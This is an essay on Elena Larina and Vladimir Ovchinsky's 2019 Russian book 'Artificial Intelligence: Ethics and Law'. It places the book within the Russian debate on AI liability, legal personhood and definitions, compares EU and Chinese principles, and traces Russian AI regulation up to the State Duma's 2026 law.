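# Elena Larina and Vladimir Ovchinsky's "Artificial Intelligence: Ethics and Law" (2019)

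## The authors and the Russian debate on AI law before the book

*Искусственный интеллект. Этика и право* ("Artificial Intelligence: Ethics and Law") is a 2019 Russian book by Elena Larina and Vladimir Ovchinsky about regulating artificial intelligence. It covers the ethical principles and early laws that had appeared abroad, and the rules Russia should have. The publisher was probably Knizhny Mir of Moscow. No catalogue record, publisher's description or review has been found that confirms the publisher or gives the month of publication, length, chapter list or intended readers.

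### The authors

Ovchinsky, born in Moscow in 1955, is a criminologist who spent much of his career in or near the police. He graduated from the Interior Ministry's academy in Omsk in 1976, served in the Moscow region's police for ten years and then worked at the ministry's research institute until 1992. He was an assistant to the interior minister from 1995 to 1997 and headed the Russian bureau of Interpol, which links Russian police with foreign forces, from 1997 to 1999. He holds the rank of major general and a doctorate in law. After a few years in journalism and the metals business, he advised the chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court from 2004 to 2011. He also belongs to the Izborsky Club, a circle of conservative, state-minded writers and analysts. His career suggests that he would treat AI as a matter of public order and national strength at least as much as of private rights,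 but this is a guess and is not based on the text.

Larina is an analyst of competitive intelligence, the lawful collection of information about business rivals. She and Ovchinsky had already published a book about AI in 2018, *Искусственный интеллект. Большие данные. Преступность* ("Artificial Intelligence. Big Data. Crime"). Judging by the titles, the 2019 book moved from the criminal use of AI to how lawmakers should respond. Begishev and Khisamova also came to AI from criminology. They published a 2018 article on the criminological risks of using AI, which Morkhat, a prolific legal writer on AI, has cited, and a 2019 article on criminal liability.

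In some of his recent journalism, Ovchinsky retells foreign press articles for Russian readers. *ИИ стал умнее людей?* ("Has AI Become Smarter than People?"; Ovchinsky, 2026), which ran in the "Translations" section of the newspaper *Zavtra*, relays a Washington Post article about the announcement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company's Astra model met its definition of artificial general intelligence. *ИИ с думой о будущем* ("AI with Thoughts of the Future"; Ovchinsky, 2026), published seven weeks later, relays a New York Times essay by Linda Kinstler on technology executives who claim to foresee the future. Both articles name the American source near the top. They appeared seven years after the book, so they are weak evidence of how he and Larina worked in 2019, but they are a reason to ask how much of the book was compiled from other people's documents.

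### Principles, soft law and legal personhood

AI ethics principles are published statements of the values that developers and users of AI should follow. They usually have no legal force. Russian lawyers already knew one example well, the ethics code for robotics engineers that the European Parliament attached to a resolution in February 2017. Karelov, Karliuk and colleagues (2018) describe the code in *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* ("International and Social Consequences of the Use of AI Technologies"), a working paper of the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow foreign-policy think tank. They list its four principles: robots should act in people's interests, robots should not harm people, people should deal with robots only by choice, and everyone should get a fair share of the benefits.

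Codes of this kind are soft law, meaning guidelines and declarations that guide conduct but cannot be enforced in court like a statute. The resolution was not binding either, since it only made recommendations to the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation. Still, ethical and legal questions can be hard to separate. M. V. Karliuk, who wrote the Council paper's chapter on ethics and law, gives the example of a driverless car that cannot avoid an accident and must hit somebody. Representatives of Mercedes said that their cars would put the passengers first. Germany's transport ministry immediately replied that such a choice would be unlawful and that the manufacturer would be liable in any event.

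Legal personhood is the status of holding rights and duties in law. People have it, and so do companies, which is why a company can own a building or lose a lawsuit. Lawmakers and judges can also extend it to other things. Karliuk's examples are New Zealand's Whanganui River, a legal person under a 2017 act, and the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture, which India's Supreme Court recognised as a juristic person in 2000. Some writers have proposed the same for AI, often under the name "electronic personhood", and the European resolution made the proposal famous. According to another passage in the Council's paper, the resolution envisages the status of legal entities for robots. This overstates the resolution, in which the Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special status for the most advanced robots in the long run, as one option among several.

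### What Russian lawyers were arguing

Russia already had a literature on AI law before Larina and Ovchinsky's book, and by 2018 it was large enough to need a guide. Petr Morkhat, of the Arbitration Court of the Moscow Region (a state commercial court), published the monograph *Artificial Intelligence: a Legal View* in 2017. Evdokimov (2018) reviewed it for a Moscow university journal in *A little bit about artificial intelligence*. A few months later, in *Bibliography in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Jurisprudence*, Frolova (2018) reviewed Morkhat's next publication for the same journal. It was a 131-page bibliographic index of works on AI, law, technology, economics and management.

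The lawyers had no agreed definition of AI, which a statute would need to set out what it covers. Morkhat's 2018 doctoral dissertation defined AI as an independent complex of software, or of software and hardware, with a human-computer interface, "technical vision", the means to interact with the world unaided, and the capacity to learn, organise and test itself and do creative work. Alexander Malyshkin, a lawyer at Vladimir State University, approved of this definition. His *Интегрирование искусственного интеллекта в общественную жизнь* ("Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Public Life", 2019) also gave a shorter one, under which a system must work autonomously and exchange data with its surroundings, learn from experience, and adapt its decisions as circumstances change. Either definition would exclude much ordinary software from the law. Morkhat's would arguably exclude a good deal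 of AI as well, since many useful systems have no vision and do nothing creative.

Most of the debate was about liability for harm. A system that learns from the outside world can act in ways its makers did not foresee, while liability law depends heavily on what a person could have foreseen. Karliuk reviewed the existing rules of Russian law that a court or legislator might extend to such cases.

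The simplest course is to treat AI as property, but an autonomous system, unlike ordinary property, can act against its owner's wishes. So can an animal, and the Russian Civil Code already applies the general rules on property to animals (Article 137), so the owner of an autonomous system would pay for the damage it causes, as a dog's owner does. Karliuk considered the analogy limited because criminal law does not permit reasoning by analogy and the rules on animals are meant for pets, which are normally harmless. Some authors preferred to apply the stricter rules on wild animals to more advanced systems, but then somebody has to decide which systems those rules cover, and strict rules might slow adoption by exposing developers to large and unpredictable claims.

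Another model is Article 1079 of the Code, which covers activities that put others at heightened risk, such as using vehicles and machinery. Whoever carries on such an activity must pay for the harm it causes unless they can prove an irresistible force or the victim's own intent. This rule is good for victims because they don't have to show that anyone was at fault. But AI systems would again have to be sorted, since a medical robot and a music recommender can hardly both count as hazards.

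Karliuk also fairly reported the case for comparing robots to companies, which is that the law holds companies responsible without supposing that they have free will or intentions, so it need not find these in a robot either. He objected that a company's acts always originate with some person or group, even if nobody can say exactly which, whereas an AI system's acts may not. He added that where companies can commit crimes at all, a court must first identify the individual who acted. Russia does not recognise corporate crime, so the analogy was even less useful there. His objection seems sound, but it applies more to criminal liability than to civil liability. A compulsory fund attached to a robot could compensate a victim whether or not the robot's acts originated with a person, and Karliuk did not pursue that possibility.

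Laptev (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Liability for its Work*, published in March of that year in the law journal of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, examined whether the law could recognise a robot with AI as a legal entity. He separately considered personhood for AI in "cyberphysical space", where digital systems and physical objects work together. He set out short-term, medium-term and long-term prospects for legislation that would define the legal capacity of robots and AI, and with it the grounds for holding the participants liable. This staged approach lets a lawyer settle who is liable today without deciding what legal status a machine might one day have. It also assumes that legislation will eventually have to define the legal capacity of machines, which a sceptic would not accept.

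Malyshkin was more cautious about the near future, concluding that there were as yet no technical, legal, ethical or philosophical grounds for AI personhood. But he was more willing to speculate about the distant future, and he argued partly from theology, because religion is the basis of many people's outlook. He contrasted the doctrine that God made man in his own image, which rules out a man-made equal, with the view of Mikhail Zakharov, an Orthodox archpriest, that people create new plants and animals by God's will and that an artificial being would be God's creature too. Following Zakharov's view to its legal conclusion, Malyshkin argued that if humanoid machines became persons, owning one would be slavery, and their makers would have to offer users something like a contract for hired labour.

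The rest of Malyshkin's article is mostly practical and covers eight more problems, from mass unemployment and loneliness to machines that surpass their makers. He saw a problem with each way of assigning liability. If the doctor or pilot who uses a system is liable, people will avoid using it. Making the developer liable would discourage the technology in much the same way, and if nobody is liable, the injured person gets nothing. He had recent cases to draw on, including the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in March 2018. He proposed compulsory insurance, with the user, developer and manufacturer jointly liable for whatever the policy did not cover. The European Parliament had also suggested compulsory insurance, backed by a compensation fund for cases with no cover. Malyshkin's joint liability would still deter users and developers where damages could exceed the policy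 limit, and he did not discuss how high that limit should be.

He also wanted rules for machines that make decisions about people's rights. They should require that the system's reasoning can be explained in a form a person can follow, and that the person can appeal to a human. He noted that Russian speeding fines already worked roughly like this, because the driver receives the photograph, place, time and speed, and can contest the fine. The Council's paper gives a contrasting case from Wisconsin, where a defendant received a long prison sentence based partly on an algorithm's estimate that he would reoffend. He challenged the use of the algorithm because its criteria were a trade secret, and he lost.

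Malyshkin's proposals on ethics are harder to accept. He called for a statute setting ethical principles for the design of AI, which would turn soft law into hard law, and for an unconditional human off-switch. Following the Russian researchers Karpov, Gotovtsev and Roizenzon, he also proposed that a system should be unable to function if it breached ethical norms. Yet he cited the same researchers as saying that norms differ between cultures and are hard to describe mathematically. He added his own example from automatic translation, in which the Russian word for "shower" appeared in English as "soul" at a World Cup venue in Russia. He put his hope in self-learning systems and in attempts to formalise ethics, such as Vladimir Lefebvre's use of Boolean algebra, but these are a weak basis for a legal requirement.

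On creative work, Malyshkin started from Morkhat's dissertation, which listed the possible owners of what an AI system produces. The rights might go to the system itself, if it became a legal person, or to one of the people around it, such as the user or the manufacturer; the system and a person might share them; the law might treat the output as an employee's work; or the work might fall into the public domain. Malyshkin chose the owner of the system, because the developer has already earned money from the sale and the prospect of rights would encourage others to buy. He proposed putting the rule in a new article of the Civil Code, 1258.1. He also suggested banning religious organisations that worship AI, after the American engineer Anthony Levandowski had founded one, and allowing damages for the distress of losing a humanoid robot. He based the proposal for damages on two Russian appeal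 rulings of 2017, under which dog owners received 10,000 roubles each for their grief.

### Law and the state

Some of the Russian writing dealt more with power than with the content of rules. In *Искусственный интеллект как социальный регулятор* ("Artificial Intelligence as a Social Regulator"), Dremliuga and Koshel (2018), writing from Vladivostok, warned that digitalisation might displace law, with program code regulating people's behaviour in its place. In their introduction to the Council's paper, Karelov and colleagues pointed to the danger of an AI arms race at a time when the great powers did not trust one another. They noted that military AI remained in a "grey zone" of international law, unlike nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which have their own treaties, and doubted that humanitarian considerations would hold states back.

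The paper's chapter on work warned that Russia had to reform its education, especially technical education, and prepare support for the groups most exposed to automation, perhaps by drawing on what it had learned from factory closures in its single-industry towns. Otherwise, the country risked becoming a kind of reservation for outdated technologies. This concern that the state might fall behind is closer to the Izborsky Club's outlook than anything in Malyshkin or Laptev is.

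In 2019 the state's role became a separate topic in the debate. A bibliography from RANEPA, the presidential academy that trains Russian officials, lists a book from that year by Volynets, Neznamov and Butrimovich on the foundations of state policy for robotics and AI. In October President Putin approved a National AI Strategy. A month later lawyers and others met at a forum in Vladivostok. The subtitle of its proceedings, VVSU's *Роботы заявляют о своих правах* (2019) ("Robots Declare Their Rights"), mentions both legal foundations and ethical standards for autonomous machines.

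## What the book reports from abroad and how much of it is compiled

Searches for a preview, a library copy, a published extract or a work quoting the book found nothing. It is therefore unknown which foreign documents Larina and Ovchinsky covered, what they left out or added, how they contrasted Western and Chinese approaches, and how much of the text they translated.

The material Larina and Ovchinsky could have used is better known. The most relevant documents are probably the European Parliament's robotics resolution of February 2017, the EU expert group's guidelines of April 2019 and the Chinese principles of June 2019. The resolution was certainly available to them, but whether the other two were depends on when in 2019 they finished writing.

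### The European documents

Russian lawyers knew the resolution mainly for its ethics code and for electronic personhood, but it also had a fairly detailed section on who should pay when a robot causes damage. The Parliament gave the European Commission two approaches to consider. Under strict liability, a victim would have to prove only that damage occurred and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. Under "risk management", whoever was best able to reduce the risk would be liable, even if they had not been negligent.

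The Parliament also thought that responsibility should depend on how much people had instructed the robot and how autonomous it was. The longer someone had trained a robot, the greater that person's share of responsibility should be. A court would then have to separate what the trainer had taught the robot from what the robot had learned by itself, which could be very difficult in practice. For the time being, the Parliament said, a human had to be responsible, not a robot.

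The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came from a group of 52 experts whom the Commission had appointed. They began with fundamental rights and derived four principles from them: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people should be able to find out how a system works and why it reached a decision). They then turned the principles into seven requirements:

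- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

A trial checklist followed, with questions a developer could answer, such as whether users know they are dealing with a machine. None of this was binding. The experts said that trustworthy AI must be lawful, but they left the law itself to other documents.

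They also admitted that their principles could conflict. Their example was predictive policing, which may prevent crime but may also involve surveillance that restricts people's liberty. They called for reasoned and accountable deliberation in such cases rather than a formula, and held that some rights, such as human dignity, were not open to trade-offs.

A former police general might well weigh that example differently. The bookseller's description of Larina and Ovchinsky's later book, *Digital Revolution* (2022), divides the uses of new technology into three groups: development by the state and society, defence and policing, and crime. It counts the first two as good. That scheme has no obvious place for harm the state does to its own citizens, which the European experts took seriously. But the description is for a different book, so it only hints at how Larina and Ovchinsky might have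 read the guidelines in 2019.

### The Chinese documents

China's government published its AI plan in July 2017. According to Литвак и Помозова (2024), the plan listed 81 goals for the period to 2030 and covered ethics and the risks to employment and private individuals' rights. In June 2019 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology added eight principles: harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusiveness and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance. Agile governance meant that regulators should respect the way AI develops while dealing promptly with risks as they appear. Like the European guidelines, the principles were soft law.

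The European and Chinese lists both include fairness, privacy, safety and responsibility, but their starting points differ. The European experts reasoned from the rights of the individual and named citizen scoring that violates those rights as a critical concern. The Chinese committee started from the common well-being of humanity and harmony between people and machines, and it did not mention scoring.

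The contrast between Chinese and EU law on AI became sharper after the book was published. In *Правовые подходы к регулированию искусственного интеллекта* ("Legal Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence"), Kharitonova (2025), a law professor at Moscow State University, describes Chinese regulation as segmental, meaning that separate rules cover separate uses of AI. The EU adopted a single general act. Neither that act nor most of China's rules existed in 2019, so Larina and Ovchinsky would have had to draw any contrast mostly from plans and declarations.

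Some Russian writers have since treated the declarations themselves as a form of rivalry between states. Alexander Fedorov's 2020 article, whose title translates as "'Ethical Artificial Intelligence' Becomes an Instrument of Politics", examined the EU expert group's principles and the defence industry's part in developing AI. Pomozova and Litvak's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition* (2025) is about rivalry over AI ethics. This reading would suit an Izborsky Club member, but there is no evidence that the 2019 book anticipated it.

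### If the book is largely a compilation

A reliable Russian-language compilation would have saved a lot of work for the many Russian officials and lawyers who would not have read these documents in English, let alone Chinese. The Chinese material would have been especially welcome. Kharitonova wrote as late as 2025 that Russian legal literature paid great attention to EU acts and too little to Chinese regulation. A. V. Razin, a philosopher at the same university, lists five documents in his lecture slides on ethical codes for AI, including the 2017 resolution and German guidance on automated driving from the same year, but none of them is Chinese.

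The book would be weaker as analysis, particularly if readers could not tell translated passages from Larina and Ovchinsky's own opinions. Careless paraphrase can also change what a document means. The European Parliament's resolution, for example, lists electronic personhood last among six possible solutions for the Commission to examine. A summary that left out the other five would make Parliament seem to have gone much further than it did.

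It is unclear whether Larina and Ovchinsky made mistakes of this kind, or whether they credited their sources the way Ovchinsky does in his 2026 newspaper pieces. Anyone with a copy could start by checking the numbered lists. If the seven European requirements or the eight Chinese principles appear complete and in their original order, the passage is probably a translation or a close paraphrase, and the reader could then check whether the book names the source.

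## The book's advice for Russia, its reception, and Russian rules since 2019

No source found so far confirms any recommendation in the book. Larina and Ovchinsky's premises are also unknown, so nobody can test their conclusions without a copy. Anyone advising Russia on AI in 2019 had to consider whether to regulate it by statute or soft law, who should pay for harm, whether a machine could be a legal person, and how much to borrow from abroad. Russian lawyers and officials have since answered some of these questions and put off others.

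### Citations and reviews

Limited searches by title and by the authors' names found no review of the book and no work that cites it, whether by Russian lawyers, Izborsky Club writers or foreign analysts of Russian thinking on AI. Web searches often miss citations in printed books and scanned articles, so readers may well have used the book.

Georgy Malinetsky, a mathematician at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, was a likely reader of the book, since he and Ovchinsky both belong to the Izborsky Club. But his article with two colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence as a Cultural Problem* (Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov, 2020), cites nothing by Larina and Ovchinsky. Its 30 references include popular books by Yuval Noah Harari and Max Tegmark and a Dan Brown thriller. The omission is mildly surprising, though the article is about culture, and the only legal text it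 cites is the presidential decree on the National AI Strategy.

Nuriev (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in the public administration system of Russia*, reviewed Russian writing on AI law and named Morkhat and the criminologists Khisamova and Begishev, among others, but not Larina and Ovchinsky. This omission too is weak evidence, because he chose a few works from what he called a wide range and his subject was public administration.

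Three longer surveys, whose reference lists remain unchecked, are probably the best places to continue looking. Filipova (2025) wrote a textbook for law students in Nizhny Novgorod, *Правовое регулирование искусственного интеллекта* ("Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence"), now in its third edition. Minbaleev, Dobrobaba, Efremov and colleagues (2024) wrote a report with the Kutafin law university in Moscow, *Правовые проблемы использования искусственного интеллекта* ("Legal Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence"). Bogdanovskaya, Vasiakina and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, an article for a journal of the Higher School of Economics.

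### The Strategy and the experiments

The National AI Strategy of October 2019 gave officials a definition of AI, which lawyers had failed to agree on. It defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and finding solutions without a preset algorithm, and achieve results at least comparable to a person's on specific tasks. Nuriev considers this definition bold and advanced. Malinetsky and his co-authors were astonished by it and compared the machine it describes to a middling genie from the *Arabian Nights*.

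The definition is broader than Morkhat's, since it does not require vision or creative work. But whether a system counts as AI depends on how well it performs, a drawback that neither reaction mentions. A bad system might not count, even though bad systems are the most likely to hurt somebody. A court could avoid this result by reading "comparable" loosely.

Malinetsky and his co-authors also observed that Russian programmes and strategies emphasised research, staff and legal provision, while the United States and China were putting their effort into building an industry. They thought the basic science was done and the remaining work was to scale the systems up, introduce them widely and feed them more data. This may be the best objection to any book offering Russia mainly legal advice, because if they were right, Russia in 2020 needed an industry more than it needed good rules.

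Access to data depends partly on the law, though, and the state changed that quickly. A federal law of April 2020 began a five-year experiment in Moscow and amended Articles 6 and 10 of the personal data law, which govern when an organisation may process personal data, including sensitive kinds such as health records. The Moscow law set up an early experimental legal regime, a temporary exemption from specified legal rules that lets developers test a technology. A general law on such regimes followed in July 2020. Driverless lorries have since run under one such regime on the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg.

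The government authorised trials of highly automated vehicles on public roads in November 2018, before the Strategy. If Larina and Ovchinsky recommended experiments the following year, the government was already experimenting.

Experiments let legislators see how a technology behaves before they write permanent rules for it, but they also expose people to risk who never agreed to take part. Badmaeva (2023), in a philosophy dissertation on the risks of AI, describes an American case that is relevant to the Moscow law. In 2017 the University of Chicago gave Google access to hundreds of thousands of supposedly anonymous patient records, which the company hoped to use to build tools that predict events such as emergency admissions. In 2019 a patient named Dinerstein sued both on behalf of everyone whose records the university had shared. An appeals court later rejected the suit because he had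 not shown any concrete harm. A Muscovite could face the same difficulty, since people whose records help to train a system may never find out about any harm this caused them.

### Soft law or statute

In August 2020 the government approved a Concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024, a planning document that bound officials more than it did companies. In October 2021 a group of large Russian companies and institutions signed a voluntary AI ethics code that covers only civilian uses.

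Some lawyers had already argued for such a mixture. Ibragimov, Suragina and Churilova (2021), in *Этика и регулирование искусственного интеллекта* ("Ethics and the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence"), published two months before the code, argued that ethics had great potential to regulate AI at the current stage of technology if it worked alongside law and technical standards. One advantage of a code is that signatories can revise it much faster than a parliament can amend a statute. Ethical questions have multiplied, and *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024), compiled and edited by A. V. Neznamov, covers 42 of them, from data privacy to digital imitations of people.

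Neznamov has a public record of taking part in the debate over several years. He was one of the three writers of the 2019 book on state policy for robotics and AI. In January 2020 he published an article on a concept for regulating the two technologies in Russia, seven months before the government approved its own, and he later edited the white paper. This doesn't prove that the government took his advice. No such record has turned up for Larina and Ovchinsky, so even if their book recommended exactly what Russia later did, that would not be evidence of influence.

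Badmaeva, who wanted a statute, reviewed a large collection of ethical and legal documents on AI and found that most were declarations, whose principles were scattered, poorly justified and open to several interpretations. She reduced the principles to six (transparency, responsibility, confidentiality, fairness, autonomy and doing no harm) and proposed them as a basis for lawmaking, which she thought had hardly begun.

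Her examples do show why voluntary assurances can be unreliable. Singapore's government had promised that data from its COVID-19 contact-tracing app would be used only to trace contacts. In early 2021 it admitted that the police could also use the data in criminal investigations. The police had this power under the criminal procedure code, a statute that overrode the promise. Parliament then passed another statute limiting the power to serious crimes. The argument for legislation therefore depends heavily on what the legislation contains, since a statute can protect people better than a promise but can also override one.

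Badmaeva also conceded that each of her six principles has unsolved problems, beginning with how to define it. She reads the Strategy's principle of transparency, for example, as requiring that people be able to explain how an AI system works and reaches its results. Malinetsky and his co-authors pointed out that a neural network gets its results by adjusting thousands or hundreds of thousands of connection weights (today's models have billions). A manager who receives a recommendation from such a system may have no way to tell a brilliant decision from a disastrous one. A statute forbidding the use of unexplained recommendations could not make these systems explainable.

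### The law of 2026

For several years Russia had a strategy, a code and some experiments but no general AI statute. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed one on 8 July 2026. Its governing council had circulated the bill on 25 June, according to *Совет ГД направил в рассылку законопроект о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* ("Duma Council Circulates Bill on Developing AI Technologies in Russia") (State Duma, 2026). According to the Duma's announcement, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* ("Law Passed on Developing AI Technologies in Russia"), the law is meant to ensure the conditions for domestic AI to develop as a priority.

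Melnikova's (2026) article in the newspaper *Izvestia*, *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий* ("The State Duma Has Passed a Law on Regulating AI Technologies"), reported that the law would take effect in September, with some provisions taking effect on 1 March 2027, if the upper house approved it and the president signed it. No report of the signature has turned up, so the law's status in late 2026 is uncertain, although bills that pass the Duma rarely fail afterwards.

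The Moskva news agency's (2026) *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* ("The State Duma Has Approved a Bill to Support AI Development") gives the fullest account of the text, but it describes the version approved at first reading, and the final text may differ. The bill covers "large foundation models", which it defines as programs with at least a billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) that can do many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. A billion is few by current standards, so the bill would reach nearly every commercial chatbot, including foreign ones that people in Russia can use.

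A law limited to large general-purpose models would probably not cover many of the systems that worried lawyers in 2019. The algorithm in the Wisconsin sentencing case was much smaller and more specialised, as are many systems that score loan applications. Malyshkin wanted people to have an explanation and a right to appeal to a human whenever a machine decides about their rights, and such a law would be an odd place for that rule.

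The bill also lets other federal laws and presidential acts set special rules for many state purposes, including defence, covert police investigations, public order, road safety, money laundering, diplomacy and public administration in general. It makes sense to treat some of these separately, since a military system can't meet the same disclosure rules as a shopping assistant. But public administration covers most of a citizen's dealings with the state. If the president can change the rules there by decree, the statute gives citizens little protection against their own government.

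This arrangement would suit a reader who counts defence and policing among the good uses of technology, as the description of Larina and Ovchinsky's 2022 book does. But not every member of the Izborsky Club shares that view. Malinetsky and his co-authors warned that AI could make everyone's movements and purchases visible, and they put the security services first among those who would benefit, ahead of criminals and multinational companies.

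Finally, the bill provides for state support for "sovereign" and "national" models. The stated aims are technological independence and the preservation of traditional Russian spiritual and moral values. CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site, put the second aim in its headline: *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* ("How Russia Will Regulate AI to Support Spiritual and Moral Values").

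Officials can check a model's independence by asking who trained it and where it runs. Its values are much harder to check, because a model can answer the same moral question differently depending on how the user phrases it. Malinetsky and his co-authors had also thought that Russia should respond to AI through its values, but they wanted to rely on culture. They held that culture and conscience regulate Russian society as law regulates the West. The legislators have instead written the values into a statute, and officials will have to decide which models deserve funding for their values.

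### Liability and legal personhood

The new law does not settle who is liable when AI causes harm. Kulikov and Kapranov (2026), in *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте* ("The State Duma Has Passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence"), published in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, explained that the law is a framework containing only general concepts and principles, and that rules on liability, the rights of robots and which systems to ban would come later.

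There are two partial answers in the meantime. The 2021 ethics code bars its signatories from delegating responsibility to an AI system and says a person or company must always answer for the consequences of the system's work. The code is voluntary, however, so a victim cannot sue under it. A 2024 amendment to the law on experimental regimes made participants insure their liability for harm caused by AI. This resembles Malyshkin's proposal of compulsory insurance, but it applies only within the experiments, and there is no evidence that his article prompted it. Outside the experiments, victims must rely on the old rules of the Civil Code, including the strict liability rule for especially hazardous activities.

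Badmaeva argued that the nature of AI makes it impossible to identify one person who is unambiguously to blame when a system hurts someone, which would make the problem harder. She may be right about blame, since a system may pass through a data supplier, a developer, an integrator and a user, each of whom behaved reasonably. But legislators can choose who pays, as they did for vehicle owners, and leave that party to insure itself or recover the money from the others. Her argument is stronger in criminal law, where punishing someone who did nothing wrong is unjust.

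Waiting is defensible for a while, because the insured experiments should produce claims, which would help the government judge how common and how expensive the harm is. But people injured before the rules arrive will have to find out in court whether the strict rule covers, say, a diagnostic program.

Legal personhood for AI still has opponents in Russia, and the new rules contain little they would object to. Uvarkin (2026), a Moscow lawyer, rejects it in *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта* ("The Autonomy of a Person and the Autonomy of AI Systems"), which he presents as an explanation of why the law will not treat algorithms as persons. He uses two Russian words that both translate as "autonomy": *avtonomiya*, which suggests self-government, for persons, and *avtonomnost*, which suggests the ability to run unaided, as a submarine or a battery-powered device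 does, for machines.

The distinction is a good one. Much of the case for electronic personhood starts from the observation that AI systems act without instructions, but acting without instructions does not mean that they govern themselves. A driverless car chooses its route without help, but someone else gives it the destination, and it has no interests of its own for a court to protect or threaten.

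However, the distinction does not refute the argument that a robot, like a company, could be a legal person merely to hold a compensation fund. The better reply to that argument is that an ordinary insurance policy or a company can already hold the money, and that making the robot a legal person might let its makers shift the blame onto it.

Russian rules so far are closer to Uvarkin's position. Under the ethics code, the defendant must be a person or a company, and the 2026 bill defines a large foundation model as a computer program, which Russian law treats as property. Kulikov and Kapranov joked, borrowing a famous line from *Crime and Punishment*, that the neural network now "has the right", but neural networks have no legal rights in Russia yet. The legislators have not formally closed the question, since they list the rights of robots among the matters for later rules, and Laptev's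 long-term stage, in which the law would define the legal capacity of machines, remains open.

### Borrowing from abroad

In a recent comparison of Russian and European rules, Nuriev finds that the two legal systems began to regulate AI at about the same time and independently of each other. He argues that European legislators have traditionally given priority to protecting citizens from interference, while Russian legislators pay more attention to the security of the state. He still wants Russia to take foreign experience into account, and he complains that EU regulation of AI is not a priority for Russian specialists. Kharitonova, writing in the same year, complained instead that Russian lawyers follow EU acts closely and neglect Chinese ones. They may disagree because Nuriev was looking mainly for work on public administration.

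His claim of independence is plausible for the early years and harder to judge for the later ones. The billion-parameter threshold in the 2026 bill dates from February 2024, when the president added a definition of large foundation models to the National AI Strategy. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, which became law a few months later, also mentions a billion parameters as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Russian drafters may have seen a draft of the European text, or both sides may have picked a round number.

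Other Russian lawyers would start from the dangers of AI. In *Правовая политика в сфере искусственного интеллекта в новых условиях многополярного мира* ("Legal Policy on Artificial Intelligence in the New Conditions of a Multipolar World"), Ovchinnikov (2024), a law professor at the Southern Federal University and an Orthodox priest, considers Russia a world leader in introducing digital technology but objects that it often does so without calculating the risks to national security. On this view, adopting another country's rules is a risk, as is adopting its software, because Russia could come to depend on either.

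The argument for sovereign models concerns software, and it is a weaker argument against borrowing foreign rules, because a country that copies a sensible liability provision does not become dependent on the country that wrote it. For instance, Russia could adopt the European Parliament's 2017 idea of compulsory insurance backed by a compensation fund and still require its ministries to use Russian models.
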